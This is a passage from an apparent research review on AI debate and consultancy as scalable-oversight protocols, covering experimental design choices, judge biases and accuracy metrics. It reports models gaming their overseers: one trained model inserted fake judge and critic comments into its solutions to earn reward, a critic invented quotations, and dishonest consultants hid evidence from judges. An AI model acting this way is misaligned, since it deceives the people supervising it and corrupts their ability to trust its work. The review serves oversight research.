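A critic who is free to agree may endorse a wrong solution. Most of the critics' mistakes in these experiments were of this kind, and they rarely invented objections to correct solutions. When a critic endorsed a wrong solution, the judge heard two speakers recommending the same mistake, whereas a critic assigned to the opposing side would have attacked it. But an assigned critic would also have had to attack every correct solution. The critics in this design didn't have to, which may be why the judges could treat disagreement as informative.

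### Models that argue falsehoods badly

Researchers assign sides to debaters to see how a judge copes with a capable liar. But the honesty training that leads some models to concede may also make them bad at defending falsehoods.

The GPT-4 consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment fit this description. Judges were right 87% of the time when the model defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. With human consultants, the pattern was reversed. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch the model in a clumsy lie or get it to argue well for the other answer, and either was a strong hint that it was defending the wrong one. An honest consultant gave no such hint, so judges always had some doubt. With only about 38 sessions of each kind, the 13-point difference could be chance. The contrast with people is less likely to be chance, since dishonest human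 consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time and dishonest GPT-4 consultants 13%.

Consultancy looks safer than it is when the consultant is bad at deceiving judges. If GPT-4 had deceived judges as often as the human consultants did, and its honest sessions had stayed the same, accuracy in AI consultancy would have been about 67% instead of 80%. Accuracy in debate would probably have fallen too, because the dishonest debater would also have argued better, so the effect on the gap between the two protocols is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models and suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful.

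In 2025, Carro and colleagues tried to measure the effect of belief directly. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. All four debaters were rated more persuasive when they argued for what they believed than against it, and consultants also won more often on the side they believed.

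That result seems to show that models argue badly against their own beliefs, but it could also reflect the judge's opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing. The researchers took this as a sign that its own opinions played a large part. When the debaters and the judge share a view, a model arguing for its own belief is also arguing for what the judge already thinks. Having the debaters swap sides makes the contest fair between them, but it can't separate the effect of the debater's belief from the effect of the judge's when both believe the same thing.

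A second measurement in the same study supports this conclusion. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, without knowing which matched the model's belief. It generally rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. The models could evidently write a good case for a position they rejected, even though they won less often with it. This may be easier to do on moral questions than on mathematics problems.

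### Why test the worst case

Critics say that assigning sides makes consultancy artificially weak, and Kenton and colleagues themselves call it a weak baseline for this reason. Defenders reply that a safety test should include the behaviour that supervisors fear. When current models can choose their side, they usually argue for the answer they believe, so these sessions contain few wrong answers, and those are mostly honest mistakes. Researchers worry about a model that knows the right answer and argues for another one, and assigning wrong answers produces that case.

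In the comments on Roger's post, a researcher who had worked on such experiments gave another reason for the even split. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room to see whether supervision adds anything. Starting both protocols from even odds makes any difference between them easier to detect. The same commenter would not use a consultant that is right only half the time to answer real questions, and thought that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the debaters also choose which answer to defend. Roger accepted the even split for studying how debate works, but maintained that anyone who wants answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

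A developer who wants to know how often a particular model would mislead its supervisors needs results from open sides, where the model chooses which answer to defend, or from assigned sides, reweighted by how often the model chooses correctly. Someone preparing for a deceptive model needs only the sessions where the debater or consultant argues for the wrong answer. For that purpose, the 74% judge accuracy that Michael and colleagues report for human consultancy is too optimistic, because it includes the honest sessions. Accuracy in the dishonest sessions was 60%. Even that figure depends on how well the consultants lied, which is a reason to use skilled human debaters, or models trained to win, instead of a chat model merely told to argue for the wrong answer.

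## Number of rounds, speaking order and who ends the debate

Once the speakers have their answers, the experimenter decides how many times they speak, in what order, and who ends the debate. Many studies use three rounds, though there is little evidence that three is best.

### What another round should do

An extra round gives each debater a chance to answer the other's false claims. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed a reasonable exchange, in which each debater can make a case, criticise the opponent's, and then defend its own.

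The last speech in a debate goes unanswered, however many rounds there are. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies this problem in a simplified mathematical model. Debaters who know that the opponent can't reply can get away with much bolder claims. Suppose the answer is a number, and the judge ends up at 40 when one debater speaks last and at 60 when the other does. Whatever the true number is, at least one of those estimates is off by 10 or more. The paper therefore suggests checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the result a lot. If it does, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth.

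The prospect of another round can also keep debaters honest, because a debater who expects a reply has a reason to avoid claims that the reply would expose. Michael and colleagues left their debates open-ended partly to keep up this pressure not to lie. Most experiments that add or remove rounds measure only how the extra speeches affect the judge. They can't measure the deterrent effect unless the debaters have learned to expect a reply.

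### What happened when researchers changed the number

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing and several models judging. In debate, judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. The researchers suspected that judges deferred less to the consultant as they asked more questions.

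With these models, debate's lead over consultancy would therefore look larger in a one-round study than in a six-round study.

The reason longer debates didn't help is less clear. Khan and colleagues inferred that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on, but another of their measurements suggests the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing the sixteen drafts of each argument were, and its ratings fell in later rounds for the dishonest side and rose for the honest side. Perhaps weak judges lose track of long exchanges that a strong model can follow. The extra text in longer debates might also confuse a weak judge, whatever the debaters write.

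For human judges, the same study has only survey evidence. Sixteen of them filled in a questionnaire partway through the project. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

Kenton and colleagues cut debate and consultancy from three turns to one and found no significant effect on model judges' accuracy in either. In a one-turn debate where both sides write at the same time, neither debater answers the other. The judges did about as well with these two opening statements as with a full debate, which is some evidence against the idea that debate works through refutation.

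Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals from their debates between a proposer and a critic. In the three pairings of models where debate had helped, the judge's performance didn't measurably change, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the solutions. But the critic in this design reads the proposer's solution before responding, so the shortened debate still contains one refutation and omits only the later exchange about it. A single independent critique provided almost all the benefit of debate, at a lower cost.

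In the two pairings where debate hadn't helped, the rebuttals seemed to change how some judges worked but didn't make judges more accurate overall. Judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves about twice as often when they read the full debate (31% against 16% in one pairing, and 53% against 25% in the other).

These experiments don't show that rebuttals are useless in training, because the models had already finished training and couldn't learn to argue differently when the rebuttals were removed. During training, a debater learns to make more false opening statements if they win, and to avoid them if rebuttals expose them and it loses. After enough training, the rebuttal round might mainly make opening statements more honest and rarely change a verdict. Deleting the rebuttals from finished debates would then show no effect, even though they had made the opening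 statements more honest. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about training, but note that speeches which don't change verdicts could still help a model explore different ways of arguing. Kenton and colleagues add that models might learn through training to make better use of later rounds.

### The null results of 2022

The debates that Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022 lasted only one or two turns and did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. They may have been too short, especially since the human debates run by Michael and colleagues averaged 2.7 rounds and outperformed consultancy.

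But Parrish's judges also had timed access to the story and couldn't ask questions, and a judge who has skimmed the story may learn more from it than from the debaters' quotations. Michael and colleagues also selected their QuALITY questions slightly differently and warn that the accuracy figures aren't comparable. To isolate the effect of the number of turns, an experimenter would have to vary only the turns, as Khan and Kenton did with model judges. Their results give little reason to think that extra turns alone would have improved the earlier studies' results, though human judges might respond differently.

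### Speaking at the same time or in turn

In a **simultaneous** debate, both debaters write each speech after seeing only the previous rounds. In a **sequential** debate, one debater speaks first in each round and the other sees that speech before replying. Over three sequential rounds, the second speaker has the last word and can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. If the three rounds are simultaneous, each debater can answer the opponent's first two speeches but not the closing statement.

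Michael and colleagues combined simultaneous and sequential turns after trying out designs on themselves. Opening statements were simultaneous so that the first speaker couldn't frame the whole debate. This also forced the dishonest debater to invent a convincing story without first seeing the honest debater's. Later rounds were sequential because direct replies kept the argument on one thread and made it easier for the judge to follow.

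They also found that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so a judge watching speeches arrive could have guessed who was lying from the timing alone. The software therefore showed the judge both speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. Consultancy has no second speech to wait for, so a judge there could in principle still notice a slow reply.

The clearest evidence of a second-speaker advantage comes from the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues on moral and opinion questions. Each of the six pairings of models produced 290 sequential debates. A judge unaffected by speaking order would pick the second speaker about 145 times, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

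The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models with the highest and lowest win rates in the study. If one model is strong enough to win from either position, the second speaker will win about half the time even when speaking second helps. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate, so other judges may not share the preference. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the advantage makes judges less accurate.

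Kenton and colleagues did have correct answers to score against, and found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. They concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. However, average accuracy can hide a large order effect when the honest side speaks first in half the debates and second in the other half. Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time when the honest side speaks second and 65% when it speaks first. The average is 75%, the same as for simultaneous debates in which the judge is right 75% of the time. Researchers need to report accuracy separately for each order to find the effect.

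Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found an advantage for the side that spoke first. In their experiment, 369 people read sequential debates between models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

The large apparent advantage for the first speaker could be due to differences between the stories. The experiment used only four, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. If the culprit was easier to identify in the stories where the true side spoke first, the same difference would appear without any order effect. The very low p-value doesn't rule this out, because recruiting more judges for the same four stories can't separate the effect of order from the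 effect of the story. Running every story in both orders would have separated them.

"Debate" can also mean a discussion in which AI models settle on an answer by majority. *When Order Matters* (2026) finds that speaking first gives a model more influence in such discussions. That result doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides, because models in these discussions can change their answers after hearing the first speaker, while opponents with assigned sides keep their positions.

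Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 study because they had found a second-speaker advantage the year before. Simultaneous turns also let the experimenter swap the two speeches in each round without making the debate incoherent. In a sequential debate, the second speech refers to the first, so reversing the order means generating a new debate.

### Position bias in model judges

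Model judges can prefer an answer because of where it appears, even when neither debater had the advantage of replying. Khan and colleagues found this **position bias** in all their model judges, and it was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers changed places, while remaining more than 98% confident. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was so biased that it always chose answer A, so it would score 100% on a test where the correct answer was always A.

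To correct for this, they had the model judge each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, and averaged the results. A judge that always chooses A then scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Judging each debate twice, with the answer order swapped, doubles the computation, and Kenton and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to mean accuracy. They had already randomised whether the correct answer came first, and the second judgement only slightly reduced the variation in their results. They learned from Khan's team that the correct answer had always come first in its single-order runs. Swapping is essential when the order is fixed like this, but randomising the order is usually enough.

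Neither remedy makes the judge less biased. Suppose position alone decides a share *b* of the verdicts, and the judge is right with probability *a* on the rest. With the correct answer first half the time:

judge accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + 0.5*b*

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, accuracy falls to 74%. Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in the other protocols, so this bias may have made debate look worse by comparison, even with balanced positions.

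### Who decides when to stop

The Khan study, the Kenton study and both Carro studies fixed the number of rounds in advance. This is simple and gives every judge the same number of speeches, but the debaters know which speech is last. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

At first, the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. The debates often ended too early, because honest debaters who knew the story overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who didn't. Judges were sometimes left with basic confusions. Debaters also couldn't always tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and opponents could bait them into arguing it again.

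Judges also ended debates too early. The researchers read the human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and attributed 25% of these mistakes to the judge stopping too soon, after one round. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. For consultancy, the figures were 8% and 4%.

Only about 24 verdicts in human debates were wrong, so these percentages represent about six and two debates. If another round had corrected all eight verdicts, judge accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That estimate is generous, because another round could also have made some correct verdicts wrong. The researchers looked for early endings only among the mistakes, so we don't know how many judges stopped after one round and were right.

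Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change in the judge's mind. Either rule would give the debaters a chance to respond without letting them know when the debate will end. Michael and colleagues also suggest rewarding judges more for being right.

Letting judges decide when to stop also makes protocols harder to compare. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies 4.0, so the 10-point gap between them was measured on sessions of different lengths. Debate did better with less text, which counts in its favour, but these figures don't show how large the gap would have been if both had lasted three rounds.

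Comparing only sessions of the same length doesn't solve this, because judges tend to stop when they feel sure. Long debates will therefore contain more of the hard questions. Here is an invented example in which half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Questions | Debate: rounds | Debate: accuracy | Consultancy: rounds | Consultancy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 95% | 4 | 85% |
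| Hard | 4 | 73% | 4 | 63% |
| All | 3 on average | 84% | 4 | 74% |

Judges' accuracy is 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy on both easy and hard questions. But among four-round sessions alone, accuracy is 73% with debate and 74% with consultancy, because the four-round debates are all about hard questions while the four-round consultancies also include the easy ones. Fixing the number of rounds avoids this problem. If judges decide when a session ends, researchers should report the accuracy and length of all sessions together, and should not match sessions by length afterwards.

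### Questions from the judge

A judge who can ask questions between rounds should be able to steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues thought this helped. In their pilots without judge questions, judges' confusions went unaddressed, but those pilots also let the debaters decide when to stop, so they didn't test the effect of questions alone.

Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions and were surprised to find that human judges were equally accurate in both. Model judges did slightly worse when GPT-4-Turbo asked questions than when there were none. Questions may not have helped because the opposing debater already raises the most important objections. A judge who hasn't read the story may also not know what to ask, and the dishonest debater can learn from a question which doubts to address. Three rounds leave room for only two sets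 of questions, so a longer exchange might give a different result.

Kenton and colleagues left judge questions out of their debates because of this finding. Elasky and colleagues did the same after their own preliminary runs showed no significant effect on accuracy.

Questions matter more in consultancy, where the judge has no other way to get evidence against the consultant's answer. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues learned to ask for longer versions of particular quotations and to challenge the consultant with arguments for the other answer. Even so, dishonest consultants could often keep the decisive passage hidden. Michael and colleagues found this problem in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, and Khan and colleagues found it in 74% of theirs. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the consultant may be hiding it, or it may not exist.

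## Length limits, quotations and equal information

If every speaker has the same word limit, a debate gives the judge twice as much text as a consultancy with the same number of rounds, and may reveal twice as much of the hidden source. Judges might do better with debate simply because they learn more, even if neither debater refutes the other. Researchers try to rule this out by limiting how much each speaker can write and quote.

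### Matching the amount of text

Both of the main human studies allowed the consultant twice as much text as each debater. Michael and colleagues allowed the consultant 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 of quotation, and each debater 750, including up to 250 of quotation. Khan and colleagues used 900-word transcripts, with 150 words for each debater's argument and 300 for each of the consultant's.

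The human sessions run by Michael and colleagues show that equal limits don't guarantee equal use. Each session total below is the number of characters per round multiplied by the average number of rounds.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Characters allowed per round | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Characters written per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| New quotation per round (characters) | 362 | 402 |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
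| Characters per session, roughly | 3,560 | 4,020 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Debate judges received about 30% more text per round than consultancy judges, but they stopped after fewer rounds, so their sessions contained about 11% less text. (Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, not of characters.) Debate judges also saw much less of the story, yet they were right more often (84% against 74%). The amount of text or evidence is therefore unlikely to explain debate's higher accuracy in this study. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because judges had no reason to believe their unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent doesn't refute it.

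In their sixth pilot experiment, Khan and colleagues checked whether debate's advantage over consultancy came from giving judges more text. They doubled the consultant's words for the first time, to match the length of a debate, and collected 318 human verdicts. Debate still beat consultancy, as it had in the earlier pilots that compared the two, but the pilot had too few questions (16) to show whether matching the length had narrowed the gap.

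### When one side writes more

Length can also distort a single debate if judges favour whichever side writes more. Khan and colleagues began to suspect this **verbosity bias** when arguments that models had revised after criticism won more often but were also much longer. To test this, the researchers told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The debaters' Elo ratings, which summarise how often they beat one another, rose with word count. Some of that rise may be deserved, because a longer argument has room for more evidence.

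The evidence for human judges is weaker. Liu and colleagues made one side wordier in some of the detective-story debates they tested. This moved verdicts towards that side by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the true effect could be zero. Pooling wordiness with three other tactics (early framing, fallacies and jargon) gives a clearer result, a shift of 8.6 points with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

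Even the pooled figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary wordiness, for two reasons. The wordier version also contained an extra supporting argument, and the researchers showed people only rewritten debates that had already moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it.

The usual remedy for verbosity bias is to reject drafts of the wrong length. Instructing models to write a set number of words isn't enough, because they miss their targets. Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They asked consultants for 200 words and accepted 140 to 300. They generated three times as many drafts as they needed, which came to 48 for each argument in the final experiments. If too few passed, they filled the gap with rejected drafts, shortening any that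 were too long.

A length limit matters more in training, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's bias. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues tried critique limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. This stopped the critic from winning by sheer length but left it other ways to sway the judge. At 150 words, it became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the exchange.

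### Limits favour the simpler story

A tight limit helps whichever side needs fewer words. Suppose a false answer sounds convincing after 100 words, but explaining its flaw takes 200. With a limit of 150 words, the judge reads the whole false argument but only part of the correction. With a limit of 250, both fit. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a fuller explanation might have helped the judge.

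A short length limit can also hurt the dishonest debater more, because the truth is sometimes simpler to argue. If one sentence in the text settles a question, the honest debater can just quote it, while the dishonest debater needs more words to explain it away.

Argument length may have little effect on how accurately people judge debates about story questions. Khan and colleagues ran a pilot that compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including the pilot, people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time. The experiments used different questions, which could hide a modest effect of length. Of the 16 judges the researchers surveyed, nine found longer arguments easier to judge and six saw no difference.

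### What a verified quotation adds

A judge who can't read the story needs some reason to believe what the debaters say about it. In Khan and colleagues' system, debaters mark their quotations, and a program searches the story for the same words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labels each quotation as verified or unverified. Judges are instructed to trust only the verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

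To measure how much the quotations mattered, the researchers ran both protocols with GPT-4-Turbo as speaker and judge, letting speakers use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. A liar restricted to quotations can pick misleading passages but can't invent events or explain away inconvenient ones. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had a similar restriction, since its players could only reveal real pixels. Khan and colleagues still allowed both, because people find such debates more natural to read and real uses of language models involve prose.

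A judge can believe a verified quotation without trusting the debater who presents it, but this helps the honest side only if it finds the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that poor choice of quotations by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong debate verdicts in their study. Michael and colleagues found a similar failure to use important evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts in their human debates.

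These results may not carry over to subjects with no text to quote. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified evidence, a liar could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. They suggest that debaters in other fields would need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Some of what a model knows from training may have no source that a judge could easily check.

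The 2026 training study had no quotation checker. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution under discussion. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped more on tasks with an article the judge couldn't see. This fits the idea that quotable evidence matters, but those judges also had the most to learn from any debater who had read the article.

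### Letting the judge check facts

Experimenters can let the judge check claims instead of certifying quotations themselves. A small experiment in 2026 did this with 106 questions about three invented continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, read a description of the relevant continent and debated for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could then ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model with access to the description, whether the text supported particular claims. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

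The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries, which is based on 39.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

A few queries made the judges worse. Two kinds of mistake explain most of the verdicts that were right without queries and wrong with them. For the 70B judge, about 60% of these verdicts were wrong because the oracle rejected an honest claim that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention any dispute, and the oracle answered no. For the 8B judge, about 80% were wrong because the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim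 by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that side.

A program that matches exact words avoids the first mistake but not the second, because a genuine quotation can be irrelevant. The experiment is a poor test of whether fact-checking can help, because the 70B judge was already right 98% of the time and queries could hardly improve its accuracy. The perfect score with 20 queries isn't evidence of improvement, since a judge without queries would be expected to make fewer than one mistake in 39 debates.

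### Matching computation

Debate also uses more computation than consultancy if it runs a second model, and a second consultant might help just as much as an opponent. To test this on programming problems, Elasky and colleagues had two copies of the same model solve each problem and defend their solutions independently. The judge ruled on both solutions.

With Qwen3.5-122B as consultant and Qwen3.5-35B as judge, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 by 0.021, from 0.695 to 0.717 (rounded). The 95% interval for this gain was −0.015 to 0.056, well below the 0.140 gain from debate. With Qwen3.5-35B as consultant and Qwen3-4B as judge, the second consultant lowered macro-F1 by 0.056. Debate had produced no gain with that pairing, so only the first pairing tests whether a second consultant can replace a critic. Elasky and colleagues call these runs preliminary and have not repeated them on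 the puzzles.

Extra computation can also go to the judge. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate's rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. A better judge therefore provided most of the benefit of a critic, but this judge was as capable as the model it was supervising, and supervisors of the most capable models may not have an equally capable judge.

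Extra training computation may not help the simpler method, which trains a model without a critic. Kenton and colleagues found that debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. But the model trained without a critic got worse after its peak, so training it longer would have widened debate's lead.

### Why everything can't be equal at once

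Experimenters can match the number of words, the evidence, the computation or the judge's time across conditions, but matching one often changes another. If a debate and a consultancy have the same total length, each debater gets half as many words as the consultant. If every speaker gets the same number of words, the debate is twice as long as the consultancy.

It is harder to give judges equal evidence than to give them equal numbers of words. Two debaters may quote the same passage, so equal amounts of quotation can reveal different amounts of the story. An experimenter could show judges the same passages in debate and consultancy, but that would remove one of debate's main advantages, that an opponent can reveal what a consultant would hide.

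*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker sees the other's. Since the judge hears both sides in both conditions, the difference between them measures the value of refutation separately from the value of hearing both sides. In the test by Elasky and colleagues, the two consultants chose their own answers, so both could defend the same mistake.

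How long judges take depends on the reader as well as the text. Liu and colleagues required participants to spend a minimum time on each speech and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words per minute, which prevents skimming but doesn't equalise reading time. If judges decide when to stop, the protocol partly determines how long they take, so forcing equal times would hide any time it saves.

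What to hold equal between conditions depends on the purpose of the experiment. A company with a fixed number of reviewer hours needs to compare protocols at equal judge time, even if one protocol reveals more evidence. A researcher studying whether refutation works needs judges to hear both sides in both conditions, even if that takes more judge time.

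## Judge accuracy and the honest side's win rate

Most debate studies report how often the judge is right, and some also report how often a debater wins. In a standard debate, these can be the same number. They differ when the debaters are unequally skilled, speak alone or choose their own sides, and the choice of measure can then change which protocol looks better.

### When the two measures agree

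In each of a study's *N* sessions, *c* is the answer marked correct, *d* is the answer that debater D defends, and *v* is the answer the judge picks.

- judge accuracy = (number of sessions in which *v* = *c*) / *N*
- D's win rate = (number of sessions in which *v* = *d*) / *N*

When exactly one debater defends the answer marked correct and the judge has to pick one of the two debaters, the honest side wins exactly when the judge is right. Its win rate therefore equals judge accuracy.

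Khan and colleagues calculate judge accuracy from debates between two copies of one model, so neither side has the abler debater. A model's overall win rate is useless in self-play because one copy's win is the other's loss, so the average is always 50%. Unlike accuracy, win rate between different models can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Khan and colleagues wanted such a measure because supervisors of very capable models may not know them.

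If the debaters differ in strength, a model's win rate when honest no longer equals judge accuracy. Suppose a strong model debates a weak one, and the strong model wins 90% of the debates in which it is honest, while the weak model wins 60% of the debates in which it is honest. If each is honest in half the debates, judge accuracy is 75%.

| Honest side | Strong model wins | Weak model wins | Judge is right |
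|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Weak model | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 75% |

Judge accuracy is 75%, which differs from both models' win rates. The judge's accuracy would be 90% if the strong model were always honest and 60% if it were always dishonest. The 60% figure is the relevant one for a developer who fears that the stronger model will be the one lying.

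Both models' win rates are 50 percentage points higher when they are honest (90% against 40% for the strong model, and 60% against 10% for the weak one). The increase is always the same for both models. If their honest win rates are *s* and *w*, the strong model wins *s* when honest and 1 − *w* when dishonest, a difference of *s* + *w* − 1, and the weak model's difference is also *s* + *w* − 1. Since accuracy is the average of *s* and *w*, this difference equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Accuracy above 50% therefore means that each debater wins more often on average when honest, even though the strong model still wins 40% of the time when dishonest.

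### Where the measures part

In consultancy, a consultant can win more often while the judge gets worse. If the consultant convinces the judge in a share *h* of honest sessions and a share *f* of dishonest ones, and the two kinds are equally common, then:

- consultant's win rate = (*h* + *f*) / 2
- judge accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2

Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive by picking the best of a growing number of drafts. Win rates rose for consultants defending correct answers, but they rose more for those defending wrong answers, so judge accuracy fell.

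Open sides also break the link between judge accuracy and the honest side's win rate, because a critic who agrees with the proposer wins or loses with it. When a single model proposes a solution and a judge approves or rejects it, the model's win rate is its approval rate. In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model with no critic, rewarding it for approval. Its approval rate kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

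If the judge may abstain, a debate has a third possible outcome. Suppose that in 100 debates the judge picks the right answer 70 times, picks the wrong one 10 times and abstains 20 times. The honest side wins 70% of the debates, but 87.5% of the judge's 80 verdicts are correct. Reporting only the second figure would overstate the performance of a judge who abstains on hard questions.

Partial rewards have a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times per solution and rewarded each player in proportion to its share of the votes. Their critic learned to object to ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections occasionally won a few votes, which could raise the critic's average reward, but they rarely won enough to change the majority verdict.

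Finally, both answers may be right, or neither. One side still wins the debate, but judge accuracy then measures only agreement with a faulty answer key. In their 2025 study of moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues had no answers marked as correct, so they could report who won but not judge accuracy. They also object to treating the assigned answer as a sign of honesty, because lying requires a speaker to *believe* the claim is false. A debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue for it just as well as the opponent argues for the right one. The honest side's win rate therefore measures how well correct answers fare, and is a poor measure of how well sincere debaters do.

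### Failures that an average hides

Two judges can have the same accuracy but differ in how far a debater can exploit their errors. One judge might be right in 96% of debates and make random errors in the rest, from which a debater in training can learn nothing useful. Another might also be right in 96% of debates but always be fooled by one trick, which debaters happen to use in the other 4%. A debater that discovers this trick in training can use it every time, and the judge's accuracy could fall to zero in debates where that debater is dishonest.

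When Kenton and colleagues trained their model without a critic, it began inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. These solutions earned high rewards even when the answer was wrong. The comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A test of the judge on the untrained model's solutions would have contained few examples of this failure.

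Reporting subgroups separately can expose some of these problems. In consultancy, the natural split is between honest and dishonest consultants. A judge who is right 75% of the time with each kind has the same accuracy as one who is right 100% of the time with honest consultants and 50% with dishonest ones, but the second judge believes dishonest consultants half the time. Researchers can't split debates with assigned sides this way, but they can split them by which model was honest, who spoke first, or what the judge believed at the start.

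Carro and colleagues (2026) planned for the last of these splits, aiming for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one, so that they could count both corrections and new mistakes. The overall result for human judges, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, doesn't show how many of each there were. Debate could have corrected 28% of the judges who started out wrong and misled nobody, or corrected half of them and misled 32% of those who started out right. Both give the same 16-point gain, but a protocol that produced the second outcome would be dangerous for a supervisor who is usually right already.

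The researchers found that when similar judges discussed a debate in a panel, a minority that started out right gave up its answer more often than a minority that started out wrong adopted the correct one. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In panels of diverse judges, the pattern reversed.

### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy depends on both how well the protocol exposes lies and how often the speaker tells the truth anyway. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% accuracy with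 no supervision.

They argue that an oversight protocol should give an AI a reason to tell the truth, so researchers should measure how much more reward it gets for doing so. Their **agent score difference** (ASD) compares two runs of the same question:

ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one in the other run. If *p*<sub>true</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>false</sub> is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is zero and the AI does as well by lying as by being honest.

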